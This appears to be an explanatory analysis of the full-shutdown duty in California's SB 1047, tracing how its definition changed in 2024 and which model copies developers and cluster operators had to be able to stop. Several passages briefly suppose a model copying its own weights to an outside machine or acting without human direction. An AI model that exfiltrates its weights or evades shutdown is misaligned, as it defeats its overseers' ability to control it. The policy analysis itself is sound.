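# Full-shutdown requirements in frontier AI legislation and the copies they reach

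## Shutting down a model that exists in many copies

A full-shutdown requirement legally requires the developer of an AI model to be able to stop it from running. The best-known attempt to enact one is California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) of 2024, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. An AI model consists of numbers in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, so a popular model may run at the same time on many machines with different owners. Much of the argument over the shutdown requirement was about which copies a developer had to be able to stop.

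State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The state Senate first passed it on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1, and Wiener amended it substantially on 15 August after advice from the industry (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). According to Tech Policy Press, the Assembly passed it on 28 August (48 to 16) and the Senate gave final approval on 29 August (30 to 9). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have applied to developers of "covered models". The final text defined these chiefly as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power, and no such model existed when Wiener introduced the bill.

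### Weights, and why copying them is cheap

That money buys the developer a set of weights, the numbers that make up a model. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model does its task well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for the bill's April hearing, reproduces a 2023 White House summary that calls weights "the most essential part of an AI system". Seven leading companies had promised the White House that they would invest in protecting their unreleased weights.

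Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing compared with training them. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Transferring it would take about a minute over a data-centre link of 100 gigabits per second, and under two hours over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. The copy works as well as the original and can be copied again. Running it takes more equipment, since the weights alone fill the memory of ten specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, but such chips can be rented by the hour.

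Developers offer their models to the public in two main ways. A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, runs in a data centre and sends only its answers to users, so the weights stay with the developer or a cloud partner. An open-weight model, which people in the debate mostly called "open source", has weights that anyone may download, so copies run on machines its developer does not control. Meta's Llama 3.1, released while the legislature was considering SB 1047, was a prominent example. Many startups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, says that outside experts can examine an open model in ways they cannot examine a closed one, but that people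 with bad intentions can also easily alter an open model.

The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model's weights. It needs very little data. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the Assembly committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text). That is about one part in 65 million of the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to a leaked and possibly unreliable figure the committee cited. The committee raised this because it doubted that an original developer could guarantee the safety of everything others might make from its model. Fine-tuning also matters for shutdown, because a successful model soon has many modified versions, and stopping the original does not stop modified versions running elsewhere. SB 1047 used the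 term "covered model derivatives" for this wider family, which included both unmodified copies and copies modified within set limits.

### What "shut down" can mean

The phrase covers at least four different acts, and they differ a good deal in what they achieve.

A developer can stop training, which ends updates to the model's weights and keeps the run from producing a more capable version. The last saved weights remain on disk, however, and the developer can resume training from them later. This is the only kind of shutdown that applies before a model has any users.

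Stopping a trained model from answering means ending the programs that load and run its weights. Everyone who depends on those programs loses the model at once, including software that calls it automatically. The weights file is unchanged, so the developer can restart the model at any time.

Cutting off users is narrower than a full shutdown. A developer may close one customer's account, or withdraw the service from a whole country, while the model keeps running for everyone else and for the developer's own staff. This is a sensible response to a customer who misuses a model, but it does nothing about a model that is misbehaving inside the company that built it.

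Deleting the stored weights is the only one of the four that a developer cannot undo, if the deletion reaches every backup. It also destroys an asset that may have cost more than $100 million, so a developer would probably do it late and reluctantly. Both committees analysed versions of SB 1047 that treated deletion separately from shutdown. Under those versions, the Attorney General could ask a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The developer's standing duty was to be able to stop training and operation. A developer could have met that duty in full while keeping the weights in storage, where a thief could take them or later management could start running the model again.

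### Six kinds of copy

Whether any of these acts is possible depends on where a copy is and who holds it. Six cases cover most of what can happen to a large model.

| Copy | Who can stop it from running | What the developer can do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own machines | The developer | Stop it and delete the weights |
| On machines the developer rents | The developer, or the company that owns the machines | Stop it and delete the weights it stored there |
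| At a cloud partner under contract | The partner, and the developer if the contract or the technical arrangement allows | Depends on the contract |
| A customer's fine-tuned version that the developer hosts | The developer | Stop it and delete the weights, whatever the customer wants |
| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the copy, or the owner of the machines it runs on | Take down its own download page |
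| Stolen or escaped weights | Whoever holds the copy, or the owner of the machines, if anyone can find them | Very little |

A controlled copy is one the developer can stop, whether it runs on the developer's own machines or on rented ones. An outside copy is one the developer cannot stop, because someone downloaded it, stole it or passed it on. The same model can have both kinds of copies. If Meta switched off every Llama model in its own data centres, the downloaded copies would keep running.

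The version of SB 1047 before the Assembly committee in June placed shutdown duties on computing cluster operators as well as developers. An operator, meaning a company that runs a large set of linked machines on which customers can train or run models, would have had to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train a covered model. An operator can see how much computing a customer buys without knowing what it is for, so the bill also required operators to record the identity and business purpose of such customers and to assess whether they meant to train a covered model.

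The cloud partner is a harder case than the landlord. The partner holds the weights in its own data centres and sells access to its own customers under its own name and terms. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud service. The partner can stop such a copy, but the developer's ability to do so depends on what the two companies agreed and who administers the software, and outsiders seldom know either. The developer has something close to control if the partner must act on its instruction within the hour, but not if the partner has merely promised to consider requests. A law that applies to copies "controlled by" the developer leaves room for argument about arrangements between these two.

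Shutting down a customer's fine-tuned version is technically easy when it is on the developer's own machines. The customer supplied examples, and the developer adjusted the weights on those machines and kept them there. But the customer may have built a product on that version, and at some point the law may treat it as the customer's model. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the August text, fine-tuning that used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model, for which the fine-tuner was responsible. Very few customers would have spent that much, but one who did would have had a shutdown duty for a model running on the developer's hardware.

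Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it loses most of its control over the model. It can remove the file from its own site, but anyone who already has the file can post it again. It can also forbid certain uses in the licence, but people may ignore the terms. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a Fortune commentary supporting the bill, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but the prohibition made no difference because nobody could take the model back. Only the people running a downloaded copy, or the company whose machines they rent, can stop it, so stopping all the copies would require finding every one.

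Stolen weights raise the same problem, but a thief is harder to find than a startup that downloaded an open model, and less likely to cooperate. Weights could also escape without a thief, for example if a model with access to its own files copied them to an outside machine. SB 1047 would have required developers to take security measures against theft, inadvertent release and escape of a covered model's weights, and to report any such incident within 72 hours of learning of it. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, former US Assistant Secretary of Defense Andrew Weber backed the bill because of this risk, warning of what could follow if an adversary stole a powerful system from a leading laboratory. Such rules offer only prevention and reporting. A developer can weigh an open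 release beforehand and a legislature can regulate it, but after a theft the developer can shut down every copy it knows about and still leave the dangerous one running.

### Why supporters wanted the duty

The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener considered the ability to shut down a model in an emergency one of the bill's two key provisions, along with the safety measures meant to prevent emergencies. The bill targeted "critical harms", which were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; harm on the same scale from a model that committed serious crimes with little human oversight; and comparably grave threats to public safety.

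An off switch is more useful against some of these than others. If a model has already told someone how to make a weapon, shutting it down stops it from helping the next person but does not take back the instructions. If a model is in the middle of an attack or is acting on its own, shutting it down may stop the harm. The possibility of a model acting on its own greatly concerned the bill's scientific supporters. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, warned that companies were building agents able to take significant actions without human direction, and that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. Their letter defended the bill as a whole and did not discuss shutdown, but the case for an off switch is clearest when a model acts without human direction.

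Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who signed the letter, argued for the shutdown duty in particular. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, he compared it to a rule that electrical grids must have circuit breakers (Lessig, 2024). The bill required developers to have the means to shut a model down and to write down in advance when they would use them, but it did not specify when a shutdown must happen. The comparison fits a hosted model, where one company runs the equipment, but it fits an open-weight model less well because each downloader runs a separate installation that the developer's shutdown mechanism cannot reach.

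Some critics doubted that the danger was real enough to require a shutdown capability. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, described the duty as an "off switch" for AI that went rogue. He said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that people significantly overstated the risk. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate committee that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" about machines getting out of control. The committee replied that leading figures in the industry had called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

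Even among supporters of SB 1047, few asked that developers be able to shut down copies they no longer held. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener wrote in May 2024 that the duty lasted only while a model remained in its developer's possession, and that the drafters had limited it so that open-source developers could comply. Bengio welcomed the duty with the same limit. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who also supported the bill, thought it helped open models, contrary to critics who expected it to destroy them, because it excused their developers from a task no one could perform. But in *Guide to SB 1047*, he did not think the exemption reduced the danger, since there would be no way to shut down a model whose weights were already public if that became necessary.

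## How SB 1047's definition of full shutdown changed in 2024

*Bill Texts* (2024), from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists twelve dated versions of SB 1047, from the bill Wiener introduced on 7 February to the enrolled bill of 3 September, the final text that went to the governor. The shutdown duty hardly changed. Before training a covered model, a developer had to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The definition of "full shutdown" determined which copies the developer had to be able to stop, and the legislature changed that definition three times, on 5 June, on 20 June and in August.

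### February to May: machines held by "a person"

The February 2024 version of the California Legislature's SB 1047, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, defined a full shutdown as the end of a covered model's operation, "including all copies and derivative models". The definition applied to computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including devices "remotely provided by agreement", such as rented servers. A "derivative model" was anything derived from another model, including an unmodified copy, a modified copy, or a combination of the model with other software. The term excluded only models trained entirely independently.

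The phrase "a person" was ambiguous. If it meant anyone, a developer would have needed the ability to stop every copy, including one that a stranger had downloaded. If it meant only the person carrying out the shutdown, the developer would have needed to stop only the copies on machines that it held or rented.

The text gave the broad reading some support. The bill defined "person" to include any individual, company, association or other nongovernmental group. The shutdown duty could have used the narrower language of the security duty just before it, which referred to weights escaping "from the developer's custody". The bill also made developers responsible for guarding against what other people did with a model. Before releasing a model it had not cleared as safe, a developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to keep others from making a derivative that caused critical harm. The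 bill's closing provisions directed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a liberal interpretation of an emergency shutdown duty might well include the copies hardest to reach.

The narrow reading fits the words better, though. Courts generally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and on the broad reading the phrase about custody had almost none. Nearly every computer is in some person's custody, so the drafters could have stopped after "derivative models". The phrase would have exempted computers held by governments, because "person" included only nongovernmental bodies, but it is hard to believe that the drafters added it for that purpose. The mention of rented machines would have been pointless too, because a rented machine is already in the possession of the company that owns it. Both phrases make sense if they were meant to specify which machines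 count as belonging to one particular person.

The bill also used "full shutdown" in its rules on developers, cluster operators and court orders, so a neutral term like "a person" suits the definition. On the broad reading, a company that only rented out machines would have needed the ability to stop copies in its competitors' data centres. Unlike a developer, which can at least keep its weights private, a cluster operator cannot control what other companies run.

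A developer's lawyer still could not have been certain which copies the requirement covered. Wiener took the narrow view in an open letter in May, but the letter would not have bound a court.

Even the broad reading would have allowed some open releases. The shutdown duty lasted only until the developer made a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A developer that could make this determination before training never needed the shutdown capability and could have released the weights under either reading. The broad reading would have blocked the open release of models for which developers could not make the determination. The bill's more favorable provisions on open-source AI therefore do not settle which reading is correct. They included an advisory committee that would write evaluation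 guidelines for open-source developers, but only for models without hazardous capabilities.

The definition of full shutdown kept its ambiguous wording until 5 June, after the Senate had first passed the bill. By 16 April the bill had become the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with "Models" in place of "Systems", and the positive safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption", but the definition still used the words "a person". That version also contained a simpler kind of stop. A developer that had mistakenly cleared a model in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This clause raised no question about anyone else's copies because only the developer had to stop operating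 the model.

### 5 June: named holders and a licence exception

On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with a "nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". The bill did not define "nonderivative model developer", but the term evidently meant whoever had trained the original model, not someone who had adapted it. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, considered the change a clarification because he had already thought the narrow reading was intended.

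The change removed most of the ambiguity. Some remained for copies on rented machines. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model and runs it on machines rented from a large cloud company. That copy is on a computer in the possession of "a person that operates a computing cluster", the cloud company. Read literally, the developer's full shutdown would have included the copy, although the developer has no access to the machine. The more sensible reading is that the definition named cluster operators because they had their own shutdown duty, and that each party was responsible for its own machines. But the definition did not make this explicit, and the question could have affected many copies because few people who download a very large model own the equipment to run it.

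A new second paragraph addressed most such cases by excluding any covered model that someone could access under "a license that was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", provided that the parties had not negotiated the licence separately. An ordinary open-weight licence meets both conditions, because anyone who accepts the posted terms may download the model and nobody negotiates those terms. A contract that gives a developer's weights to one chosen cloud partner meets neither. The drafters apparently wanted to exclude open releases but still cover private deals. According to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an article from the government-relations firm MultiState, supporters of open-source models had worried that only closed-source models could meet the shutdown requirement.

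The exception may also have excluded hosted models from the definition. It depended on "access" to a model, which is what a hosted service sells. Someone who signs up for a chatbot usually accepts standard terms without negotiating, often including a licence to use the service. If those terms counted, a model running on its developer's own machines and serving the general public would have been outside the definition, while copies the developer ran for large customers under negotiated contracts would have stayed inside it. Another part of the bill required developers who sold access to publish a uniform price schedule and forbade unlawful discrimination in price or access. This made the problem worse, because more uniform terms gave a company a stronger claim to the exception.

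A court would probably have resisted this result, which exempted the models that a developer can most easily shut down. It could have pointed out that the pricing provision referred to a hosted service's "terms of service", whereas the exception referred to a "license". Hosted services also usually reserve the right to refuse or suspend customers, so the court could have treated their permission as discretionary, at least on paper. The court's natural solution would have been to limit the exception to copies that people received under a licence. But the exception applied to "a covered model" and did not mention copies. A developer that had released its weights under a standard licence could therefore have argued that the whole model was exempt, including the copies in its own data centre.

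The exception lasted 15 days, and no court ever had to rule on it. During that time, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, complained that the exception was hard to interpret.

### When a fine-tuned model stops being a derivative

The 5 June version also changed which models counted as derivatives. Until then, a model built on another remained a derivative no matter how much more it was trained. Mowshowitz considered this the bill's biggest problem, because a developer that released its weights might have been liable for a quite different model that someone else trained from them. Under the new rule, a model stopped being a derivative once its fine-tuning had used more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original.

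If an original model took 2×10^26 operations to train, the threshold is a quarter of that, or 5×10^25. A customer who fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations (0.005 percent of the original) has made a derivative, while a company that uses 6×10^25 (30 percent) has made a separate model. Fine-tuners could work this out only if they knew how much computing power the original had taken, so the bill required developers who allowed fine-tuning to give them enough information to do so. Mowshowitz described this as having to disclose the number of operations so that others could divide it by four.

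The rule excluded the separate model from the original developer's full shutdown, even if it ran on that developer's machines, but did not clearly give the duty to anyone else. The fine-tuner owed a shutdown capability only if its model passed the thresholds for a covered model, which included one of 10^26 operations. The company in the example had spent 6×10^25 operations of its own, so its model was covered if the original training also counted towards the total. Otherwise, nobody had to be able to shut the model down. Counting all the training seems the more natural reading, but the drafters had not addressed the point.

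The amendments of 20 June replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations, at which the fine-tuner became responsible for the model. This was 30 percent of the operations used to train an original model at the 10^26 minimum, slightly above the old threshold, but 3 percent for an original that took 10^27. As models grew, responsibility would therefore have passed to the fine-tuner after a smaller share of extra training. The amendments also dropped the disclosure rule, since nobody needed to know how many operations the original had taken any more.

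### 20 June: "a covered model" without a qualifier

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition for its hearing on 18 June. It approved the bill by 8 votes to 0, and the Assembly made the amendments on 20 June, according to the legislative history kept by FastDemocracy (2024), another tracking service. A full shutdown now meant stopping "any of the following":

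- the training of a covered model
- "a covered model"
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer"

The new definition dropped the list of machines and the licence exception, and included training for the first time. Earlier versions had referred only to a model's operation, which left room to argue about whether a half-trained model was operating. The committee explained that companies could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, so the model itself would not need a switch.

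The word "controlled" was narrower than the old phrase "custody, control, or possession". A developer that stores a customer's fine-tuned version on its own servers possesses that version, but a customer with a strong contract might argue that the developer does not control it. The bill did not define control, even in its enrolled text.

The second item on the list caused a different problem because it had no control limit. When one item in a list has a limit and the item beside it doesn't, lawyers often assume the drafters left it out on purpose. A downloaded copy of a covered model is itself a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, so it arguably meets the definition of a covered model. By this argument, the June rewrite restored the broad reading, which required a developer to be able to stop its model wherever anyone was running it.

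The rest of the rewrite supports the opposite reading. Its new term "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies, so downloaded copies fell under the third item, where the control limit applied. If the same copies also came under the second item, the limit would have had no effect. The second item was presumably meant for the original, which the developer holds. The committee's intention is also clear, since its analysis describes the amendments as excluding derivatives outside the developer's control. The committee had listed derivatives separately because most duties in the earlier version applied only to a model that was "not a derivative", so a developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt.

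There is little difference between an original file and a copy. Loading a model's weights from storage onto chips makes a copy, and so does moving them to a new data centre. A law that treats originals and copies differently can lead to disputes over whether a running model is the original or a copy.

The phrase "any of the following" was arguably a worse drafting error, because it affected controlled copies. If stopping any one of the three items counted as a full shutdown, a developer that could halt training but not switch off its public service had the required capability. The committee probably meant stopping whichever of the three were running, but the definition did not say this.

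The same amendments extended the shutdown duty to more models by abolishing the limited duty exemption, which was removed partly because it required developers to certify a model before it existed. Before the amendments, a developer that certified its model under the exemption did not have to be able to shut it down. From 20 June, every developer of a covered model had to be able to shut down every copy it controlled.

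### August: the same limit on both items

The Assembly's appropriations committee passed further amendments on 15 August, by 11 votes to 3, and they entered the bill on 19 August, which is why accounts of the bill give both dates. The August text changed "any of the following" to "all of the following", and the second item became "a covered model controlled by a developer". More amendments followed on 22 August, but the enrolled bill kept this wording. The bill now required a developer to be able to stop training, the model and its derivatives. On any straightforward reading, the duty no longer extended to copies outside the developer's control.

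A small part of the February problem remained because the definition still referred to "a developer", while the bill's rules on security and incident reporting referred to "the developer". Suppose one large company releases a covered model openly, and a second company that has trained its own covered model downloads it. "A developer" then controls the downloaded copy, but it is not the developer that made the model. A court would almost certainly have read the phrase to mean the developer carrying out the shutdown, for much the same reasons that favoured the narrow reading in February. In any case, only a handful of companies could have been in the second company's position.

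The August amendments also introduced what looks like a drafting mistake. They added the $10 million cost condition to the fine-tuning rule, which protected smaller companies, but they also added it to the definition of a derivative. As written, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Almost all fine-tuning costs far less than that, so an ordinary customer's version did not fit the part of the definition meant to cover it.

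Two other arguments could bring such a version within the definition. Any copy combined with other software was also a derivative, and a deployed model nearly always runs with other software. A lightly modified copy of a covered model is also arguably still a covered model, since its original training passed the threshold. A court would probably have accepted one of these arguments for a version running on the developer's own machines, because the item has little purpose if it leaves out nearly all the models it was written for.

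### The definitions applied to six kinds of copy

The table shows whether a developer's full shutdown would have included each kind of copy under each version of the bill. The February version has two columns, one for each meaning of "a person". Its wording stayed in the bill until 5 June.

| Copy | February: anyone's machines | February: machines of the person shutting down | 5 June | 20 June | August |
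|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the licence exception applied to hosted access | Yes | Yes |
| On machines the developer rents | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same doubt | Yes | Yes |
| At a cloud partner under contract | Yes | Unclear | Yes on a literal reading, if the partner operated a computing cluster | Probably only if the developer controlled it | Only if the developer controlled it |
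| A customer's fine-tuned version that the developer hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 25 percent of the original computing power | Yes, if hosting amounted to control | Probably, despite the $10 million slip |
| Downloaded open weights | Yes | No | No, under a standard licence | Probably not | No |
| Stolen or escaped weights | Yes | No | No, except on a literal reading if the copy ran on a computing cluster | Probably not | No |

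Most of the public argument was about downloaded weights, but the bill's treatment of them changed less than that argument might suggest. If the narrow reading of the February version was right, no version required developers to shut down downloaded copies, and the later amendments mainly made this harder to dispute.

The treatment of a cloud partner's copy changed more. In February it was unclear whether a partner that served its own customers had "provided" its machines to the developer. The 5 June version named cluster operators, and its exception did not apply to negotiated licences, so it gave the strongest basis of any version for including the partner's copy. After 20 June the definition covered only copies that the developer controlled, so a developer could have put a partner's copy outside its shutdown duty by giving up the right to switch it off.

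The 5 June exception could not apply to stolen weights, because a thief has no licence. If the thief ran them on machines rented from a cluster operator, the bill's literal wording then included that copy in the developer's full shutdown but left out an identical copy that someone had downloaded lawfully. The distinction has some safety justification, but it seems to have been accidental.

### Incident reports limited to controlled copies

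The duty to report safety incidents narrowed along with the definition. In February it covered every incident "affecting a covered model", including malicious use of the weights, whoever held the copy. A company that had released its weights might have had to report serious misuse of a downloaded copy if it heard about it.

The 5 June version extended incident reporting to derivatives, but only to those within the developer's custody, control or possession, and it referred to the definition of full shutdown for the meaning of those words. Because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, the reporting requirement no longer covered most incidents involving downloaded copies. The 20 June version shortened the phrase to derivatives "controlled by the developer". A summary of the July version by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) describes the same limit, and the limit remained in the enrolled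 bill.

In August, the definition of full shutdown was limited to what the developer controlled, but the reporting duty for "the covered model" itself never gained that limit. Developers therefore still had to report a theft of their weights. They did not have to report what the thief later did with them, because the stolen copy was a derivative that the developer did not control. Mowshowitz objected that this undermined the bill's safety purpose.

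His objection is stronger for incident reporting than for shutdown. A developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's machine, but it can tell the state what it has learned about that copy, and the 72-hour deadline began only once the developer learned of the incident. Limiting the reports to copies that developers controlled saved them a modest amount of work but meant the state would hear less about copies that nobody could recall.

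## What the final bill required of developers and computing cluster operators

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to be able to stop the models they controlled, and operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off certain customers. The operators' duty attracted much less attention, though cutting off a customer could stop copies of a model that its developer had no way to stop.

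### Who counted as a developer

A company became a developer by training a covered model. A new model was covered if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of an existing covered model was itself covered if the fine-tuning both used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The cost was the developer's reasonable assessment of the price of renting the computing power at average cloud rates when training began. Salaries and data did not count, and a company that owned its chips still had to use the rental price. If 10^18 operations cost $1, a new model reaches the 10^26-operation and $100 million thresholds at the same point. At 30 cents, 10^26 operations cost only $30 million, and a developer needs about 3.3×10^26 to reach $100 million. Mowshowitz expected prices to fall far enough by 2027 that the dollar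 amounts would decide most cases. From that year a state agency could have changed the operations thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from inflation adjustments.

A company whose fine-tuning fell below the threshold was not a developer and had no shutdown duty. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a company had to do the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning itself, so it would not inherit a duty from earlier work on the same model. He expected courts to see through companies that split a fine-tuning run to stay below the threshold.

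Fine-tuning also apparently did not count towards the thresholds unless the starting model was a covered one, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out. A company could take an open model trained with 9×10^25 operations, just under the limit, and add another 5×10^25. The resulting model would have had 1.4×10^26 operations of training, but on this reading nobody would have needed to be able to shut it down.

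### What a developer had to do

The duty began before training, so a company planning a covered model had to estimate the size of its first run in advance. So did a company planning a large enough fine-tune, because the bill treated that as the initial training of a new covered model. The developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", which the bill did not define. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, developers could choose their own method.

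The bill required each developer to write its own conditions for a shutdown into a "safety and security protocol" and to follow that protocol. The protocol had to describe the conditions in detail, and its requirements had to be objective enough for an outsider to check. For example, a developer that promised to shut down any model that copied its own weights to an outside machine would have broken the law by keeping such a model running. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and the Attorney General could ask for the full version.

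A developer could change its conditions, though. The protocol had to describe how it would do so, and the developer had 30 days to publish any material change. A company could therefore have relaxed a condition during an incident and told the public afterwards.

As a partial backstop, the bill separately prohibited developers from using a covered model, or offering it to others, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that discovered such a risk in its hosted model would have had to take the model out of service, whatever its protocol said. But the prohibition did not apply to training and evaluation, so the developer could have kept the model running in its own laboratory, where it might still do damage by acting on its own.

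The developer had to consider, "as appropriate", whether a full shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously damage security, the economy, public health or safety in California. If a hospital network used the model to sort emergency calls, the developer might give it an hour to switch to a backup. *Regulating the Future* (2024), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, described the risk of disruption as a factor in deciding whether to shut down at all. The bill's phrase "when enacting a full shutdown" fits a decision about how to shut down at least as well. Under either reading, the developer only had to weigh the risk, and it could not do that properly without knowing what its customers used the model for.

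The developer's obligations did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a contract between the developer and a federal body. A contract that promised a military agency uninterrupted service might have exempted that agency's copy of a model, but the developer still had to be able to shut down every other copy it controlled.

### Audits and penalties

From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance, including with the shutdown duty. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the report. The bill did not require the auditor to watch the developer shut a model down. The Government Operations Agency was to write binding rules for audits, which could have determined whether auditors tested the shutdown capability or only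 read documents about it. The agency would have had until January 2027 to issue the rules, a year after the first audits were due to begin.

The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General. A court could fine a developer only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The harm could be far smaller than a "critical harm". The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $150 million, the maximum fines would be $15 million and $45 million.

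A developer that never built an off switch would have faced no fine until harm occurred or was imminent. Mowshowitz called this a big compromise, and a rather scary one given the size of the possible harms. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order the developer to comply before any harm occurred, but Calvin noted that California courts grant such orders only against conduct that threatens irreparable injury. The August amendments also removed full shutdown and deletion from the list of court remedies. A court could still have granted any other relief it thought appropriate, so it could probably have ordered a shutdown, at least of the copies the defendant could reach.

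### The second switch, in the data centre

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could be used to train AI, were connected by data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A leading training chip of 2024 performed about 10^15 operations per second at the precision then usual for training. The smallest qualifying cluster would therefore need roughly 100,000 chips, or fewer if the operator counted faster, less precise arithmetic. At full speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

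Once a customer used computing resources "that would be sufficient to train a covered model", the cluster operator had to check the customer's identity and plans and be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

That last phrase is broad enough to include models that are not covered models and models that the customer did not train. Suppose a large business downloads an open-weight model and serves it to millions of people from a rented cluster. The model's developer cannot stop that copy and had no duty to, but the bill required the cluster operator to be ready to stop it by turning off the machines.

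A cluster operator could have had to stop everything a customer had on the cluster in order to stop one model, because the bill did not require it to find out which finished models the customer was running. It only had to check the customer's business purpose and any plans to train a covered model. Unlike the developer, the operator also did not have to write down when it would use its shutdown capability, consider the effect on critical infrastructure or hire an auditor.

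Summaries of the bill often left this duty out or narrowed it. The legislative digest at the front of the enrolled bill and the supporters' section-by-section summary both mention the checks on customers but not the shutdown capability. Gibson Dunn described the duty as covering computing power used to train covered models, which leaves out computing power used to run finished models. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) warned that customer checks and a "kill switch" would drive business away from American cloud companies, but it attributed the switch to the developer. A later law paper, *The Law of Stop* (2026), does cite the provision as extending the shutdown capability to cluster operators.

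In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a civil liberties group, objected that an earlier version of the bill did not make clear how officials could request or demand a shutdown from an operator. It said this could give the government control over models that people were using lawfully. The final bill required operators to have a shutdown switch but did not require anyone to use it, and it still gave no official an express power to make an operator do so. The Attorney General could sue over a violation, but someone running a downloaded copy might not have violated anything. To stop such a copy, the operator could have acted under its contract with the customer, or a court could have relied on some other law.

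Most downloaded copies also used far too little computing power to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A model with 400 billion weights fits on about ten chips, which would need more than 300 years to perform that many operations. At roughly two operations per weight for each token, a customer would have to generate about 340 billion tokens a day to reach the threshold in a year. The bill did not specify a period over which an operator should add up a customer's use. A customer could also stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several cloud companies, and a company running a model on its own machines was not a customer of any operator.

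The limit was ambiguous. "Covered model" included a new model made by fine-tuning, so computing power worth a little over $10 million was arguably "sufficient to train a covered model". The definition of a developer supported this reading, because it treated a large fine-tune as a form of initial training. Mowshowitz read the provision as applying to customers who could train a model costing over $100 million. Under the lower figure, it would have applied to many more customers, including some who only ran models that others had made.

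An operator that failed in these duties would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. Unlike the developer's fine, the operator's did not depend on harm, so the Attorney General could have acted immediately against an operator lacking a shutdown switch. But the fines were small compared with the cost of a training run over $100 million, and Mowshowitz worried that an operator might choose to pay them.

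### Copies that the definitions missed

Both duties depended on control, which the bill did not define, and a cloud partner's copy of a model could have fallen outside both. If the contract leaves shutdown to the partner, the developer may not control that copy. The partner's customers, who only send questions and receive answers, do not control it either, so the duty to cut off customers' models would not apply. The bill may therefore not have required anyone to be able to shut the copy down, even though the partner could do so easily.

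Some later accounts leave out control. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), for example, describes a full shutdown as completely halting the model, which no developer could do once others had downloaded copies.

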